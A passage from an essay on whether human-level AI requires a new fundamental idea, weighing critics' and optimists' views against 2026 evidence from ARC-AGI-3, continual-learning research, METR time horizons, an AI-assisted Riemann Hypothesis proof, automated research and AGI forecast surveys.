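Yann LeCun is a persistent critic of language models. In early 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that scaling them up would not be enough to reach human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). In September 2026, after leaving Meta and starting his own company, he still called them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to an Alliancy article. He thinks a machine needs a model of how the physical world behaves, which it can use to plan, and that this model should leave out details nobody could predict. If someone pushes a glass off a table, the model should predict that the glass will break but not where each piece will land.

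Sutton thinks the problem is what language models learn from. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they learn what a person would say next, whereas an animal learns what will happen when it acts. He said a language model has no goal in the world, so nothing that happens there can show that it was wrong. He wants machines that learn continually from their own experience. He thought language models depended so heavily on human knowledge that they might become another example of the mistake he had described in his bitter lesson, though many people had taken them as proof of that lesson.

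Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that AI had gone through an age of scaling from about 2020 to 2025 and was returning to an age of research. He complained mainly that models generalise much worse than people. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well in competitions, and later has a better career. Sutskever guessed that a machine able to learn like a person was 5 to 20 years away.

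The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic AI. According to the Spanish newspaper Expansión, in September 2026 he disputed claims that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was AGI.

Demis Hassabis and Andrej Karpathy hold views in between. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of the decade and said it might take one or two more breakthroughs. He has named continual learning, long-term planning and consistency as weaknesses of current systems. Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He also thought continual learning was missing, but he described the remaining problems as difficult and solvable, so they might take a decade of ordinary hard work rather than a breakthrough.

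Amodei expects present methods to go furthest. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he said he still believed, as he had written in 2017, that computing power, data and a training goal that scales matter much more than clever techniques. He thought gains from reinforcement learning were following the same kind of smooth curve as gains from pretraining. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in October 2025 that deep learning systems might be less than a decade away from superintelligence.

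All of these people stand to gain from being right. Fortune points out that predictions of imminent AGI help to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computers. LeCun and Sutskever run companies whose appeal to investors rests on the claim that the big laboratories are missing something. The reasons given on each side therefore deserve more attention than the job titles of the people giving them, and most of the critics' reasons concern testable abilities.

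*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay from Google DeepMind, discusses several of the same weaknesses. According to the Russian summary *Что будет после AGI* (2026), Genewein thinks language models are still limited in continual learning, modelling the world, making decisions and forming fundamentally new concepts. Researchers disagree on whether improving existing designs will fix these problems or whether new approaches are needed.

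### Learning a new task

ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), measures whether a program can work out an unfamiliar task for itself. The player faces a series of small games on a grid, without instructions, and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The score also depends on how few moves the program needs. A program that needs twice as many moves as a person gets only a quarter of the marks, so a very low score can mean that it eventually won by trying nearly everything.

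When the test came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September.

Astra got that score with the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows the model each position, passes on its moves and controls which of its earlier notes it can still see. With a different harness, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing those notes, the same model scored 99.9% on the same day. So more than a third of the total score depended on the harness. This is useful engineering, but hardly a new fundamental idea.

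The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is harder to explain, because companies publish little about how they train their best models. Two rival companies made large gains within six months, and improvements to familiar training methods would explain that more easily than a secret breakthrough at one of them. The companies may also have trained their models on similar games. That would make the result weaker evidence that the models can learn something new, though people who play a lot of games also get better at unfamiliar ones.

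Sceptics could reasonably have cited the 0.50% in March as evidence that language models couldn't learn new tasks, but by September that argument was much weaker. The games are still small worlds with fixed rules and a definite way to win, and the foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

### Learning after training

A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release. The model can use information in its context, the text it is currently processing, but that information is lost when the conversation ends unless another program saves it. A person who starts a new job, by contrast, keeps getting better at it for months.

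Developers have mostly dealt with this by making the context longer and letting models keep notes. A context of a million tokens, or pieces of words, holds about 750,000 English words. That would cover about 37 working days for an employee who reads and hears 20,000 words a day at work. After that, the model or the software around it has to summarise or discard something. The model also has to reread its notes, as a person with amnesia might reread a diary.

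Amodei told Patel that this might be enough, because models already know so much from training and can learn a good deal from a long context. Sutton thinks it can't replace learning from experience. The ARC-AGI-3 results partly support Amodei, since better note management helped Astra so much, but they don't show that notes would work over months of varied work.

The more ambitious approach is to let the model change its own weights. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model read a passage, write notes about it, and train on them. The model then answered questions about the passage without seeing it. Training on the passage alone raised its accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.5%, but training on notes it had learned to write raised it to 47%. But as the model trained on one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

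This remains the best candidate for a missing idea. Hassabis, Sutton and Karpathy all name it, though they disagree about much else, and progress so far has come mainly from longer contexts and better notes. No widely accepted test measures whether a model improves over months on a job, so it is hard to tell how serious the problem is.

### Learning from as little as a child does

Children hear far fewer words than language models are trained on. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on realistic amounts of language, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 110,000 times as many.

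LeCun uses a different comparison. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

A training set of 30 trillion tokens at 3 bytes each comes to 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, so by his count the child has already received slightly more data than a large language model. He concludes that machines should learn from video as well as text.

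But children who are born blind also learn to speak and reason, with little or none of that visual data. Most of the data is very repetitive too, since a wall looks much the same from one second to the next. The comparison shows that children learn from more than text, but not that visual data is the reason they need so few words.

In the first BabyLM Challenge, in 2023, the winning entries trained on 100 million words or fewer and scored higher on the organisers' tests than models trained on trillions of words. They used an improved version of an existing transformer design. However, the tests mostly covered grammar and sentence understanding. No model trained on only as many words as a child encounters has matched a teenager at writing software or discussing history.

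The companies with the largest models have mostly avoided this problem by finding more text and making better use of it, so there has been no breakthrough that makes models learn as efficiently as a child. Human-level AI may not need one, because it only has to do people's intellectual work, and a company can train a model once and copy it as often as it likes. The inefficiency matters more in work where little data exists, such as studying a rare disease. If a model can't apply what it learned elsewhere to such a field, training it on another trillion words about other subjects may not help much.

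### Getting through long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, compared with about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 in 2023. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

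Most jobs need a machine that succeeds much more than half the time. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested in 2025 that an agent might have roughly the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. Its success rate would then shrink like the remaining amount of a radioactive substance. With a half-life of 16 hours, the longest task it could finish with 80% reliability would be

16 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 5 hours,

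and with 99% reliability about 14 minutes.

On this model, reaching 99% reliability on an eight-hour task requires a half-life of about 550 hours, around five doublings from 16 hours. Recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months, so this would take less than two years and wouldn't require a new idea.

METR's measurements are less encouraging than Ord's formula. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, was a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability. From that, Ord's formula would predict about 93 minutes at 80% reliability, but METR found only 27. One likely explanation is that some fairly short tasks contain something a model can't do at all, so a more consistent model would still fail them.

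Even so, this gap has narrowed quickly and without an obvious breakthrough. The gains came from larger training runs, reasoning training and practice with tools. But METR's tasks are mostly in software, where a computer can often check the result. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

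### Original research

Research is probably the most demanding test of whether machines can have new ideas. The evidence from 2026 is mixed.

In two case studies published in July as *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues took research questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both results. A check on one of the papers with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases are very few, but they suggest that running experiments had become easier for these agents than producing a result experts would accept.

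Four months later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. They had worked on it for about six weeks, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

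The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A small program called a kernel does the checking. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written several versions of this kernel in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day, and a rewrite of about 76,000 lines has since passed independent checks too. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, still lists the problem as open because ordinary peer review takes much longer.

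The proof matters to the dispute about breakthroughs because it may have required a new mathematical idea. In an interview that March, quoted by Understanding AI, Terence Tao said people prized the problem partly because they were fairly sure it needed a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If they were right, a machine trained by known methods helped to find one, which would be evidence against the view that such machines can only rearrange what people have written.

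Nobody can yet say how original the machine's proof is, because mathematicians are still working out why it succeeds. The result may owe something to Alpöge, an expert who chose the problem and worked on it throughout. An Italian mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had also written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with colleagues months earlier. Others are still checking that draft, but if it is correct, the idea was within reach of a person.

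Other results from the same period are less secure. On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a Lean proof that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different. This problem is related to the famous question of whether every problem with easily checked answers is also easy to solve. Lean can check that a conclusion follows, but not that the formal statement means what people think it means. Lean's library already contained a statement of the Riemann Hypothesis that people had vetted. For VP and VNP, VentureBeat reports, Anthropic's paper admitted that the match between the formal statement and its intended meaning "was judged only by AI readers".

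Both companies also claimed to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that some problems can be solved only by trying nearly every possible answer. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are helping to organise an independent review. Impagliazzo said in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that he would have preferred the discovery to come from a person who could explain their thinking.

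Physics has no equivalent of Lean for checking whether a theory is true. In November Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, posted an 83-page paper, written with Astra's help, that tries to combine quantum mechanics with gravity. It is unverified, and other physicists dispute it. Nathaniel Craig worked with Astra on an old problem in describing the known particles on a grid of points in space and time, and called the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice".

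The July case studies and the mathematical results may differ because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. A computer can check a proof, but it can't judge whether a research paper is interesting or its evidence is convincing. The mathematical results therefore look like very large gains from familiar methods in a field that suits them unusually well. The models used in November were also newer than those tested in July, so general progress may explain some of the difference.

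The proof partly supports Marcus and the AAAI respondents who wanted more symbolic AI. Lean is a symbolic system, and without it people would have had little reason to trust 17 million lines of code. But the neural network, with Alpöge, found the proof that Lean checked.

### Could machines find the missing idea?

Everybody in the 1990s debate except Yudkowsky and a few of his correspondents assumed that people would do most of the research. If machines can do that research, a missing idea may delay human-level AI much less than McCarthy supposed.

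Moravec argued that many discoveries depend on luck, and therefore on the number of attempts. Suppose finding a particular idea takes an average of 200,000 years of one researcher's work. A field of 10,000 researchers would need about 20 years. If software added the equivalent of 90,000 more researchers, the field would need about two. According to *Что будет после AGI*, Genewein thinks an intellectual task that costs a billion dollars in computing today might cost a thousand dollars in ten years, which would allow many more attempts.

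But researchers also need computers for their experiments. If there were only enough computing power to test the ideas of 20,000 researchers, the search would still take about ten years, however many machines were proposing ideas. An automated search that runs small tests first could also discard the idea it was looking for if that idea works well only at large scale. The transformer's advantage over older networks, for example, was much smaller on small computers than on large ones.

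Companies have begun to measure how much of this work their models do. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. However, people supervise the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from the same month, announced an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days while "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

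Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI improving its successors "is starting to happen across the industry". About a quarter of the Cybernews respondents agreed that this was already possible, but 35% thought it would take 3 to 25 years. The company figures mostly describe work inside the existing approach, such as writing code and running experiments. They don't show that a machine can recognize that a whole field is going in the wrong direction, which LeCun and Sutton think somebody has to do.

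Automated research also makes the word "breakthrough" harder to apply. Suppose present methods produce a machine that is good at research but not yet at human level, and it discovers how to learn continually. Human-level AI would then have needed a new idea, as McCarthy expected, but companies would have reached it by continuing the existing kind of work, as Moravec expected.

### How the definition changes the forecast

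AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about when they expect human-level AI. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest results, which AI Impacts collected in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied, leaving 1,580 usable responses. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

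When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. This is odd, because an occupation consists of tasks, and if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. The 56-year gap probably has more to do with what people picture when they read each question than with the definitions, though AI Impacts says it isn't clear why the gap is so large.

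Other forecasts use different tests. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the question about "weakly general" AI requires one system to pass a set of tests in conversation, mathematics and a video game. The harder question also requires it to assemble a complicated model car, so part of the four-year difference between the two dates is due to robotics. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked about a machine better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

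| Who made the forecast | What has to happen | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a fixed set of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A harder set, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | Better than 90% of professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
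| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines can automate every occupation | 2098 |

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, and the institute's experts gave that an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so they apparently put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%, and their middle estimate without that assumption is later. The institute says recent results suggest that its typical expert is underestimating progress.

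Some of these forecasts are also out of date. AI Impacts collected its answers before most of the reasoning models existed, and even the Metaculus figures predate Astra and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. VentureBeat reports that on November 25 DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg brought forward a forecast he had held for nearly two decades.

Some people who think AGI needs a breakthrough also think it is close or already here. In the Cybernews survey, 54 of the 103 respondents said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 68 said that it already exists or will arrive within five years, so at least 19 said both. McCarthy thought the missing ideas made the date impossible to predict, but these researchers apparently think the ideas have already been found or soon will be.
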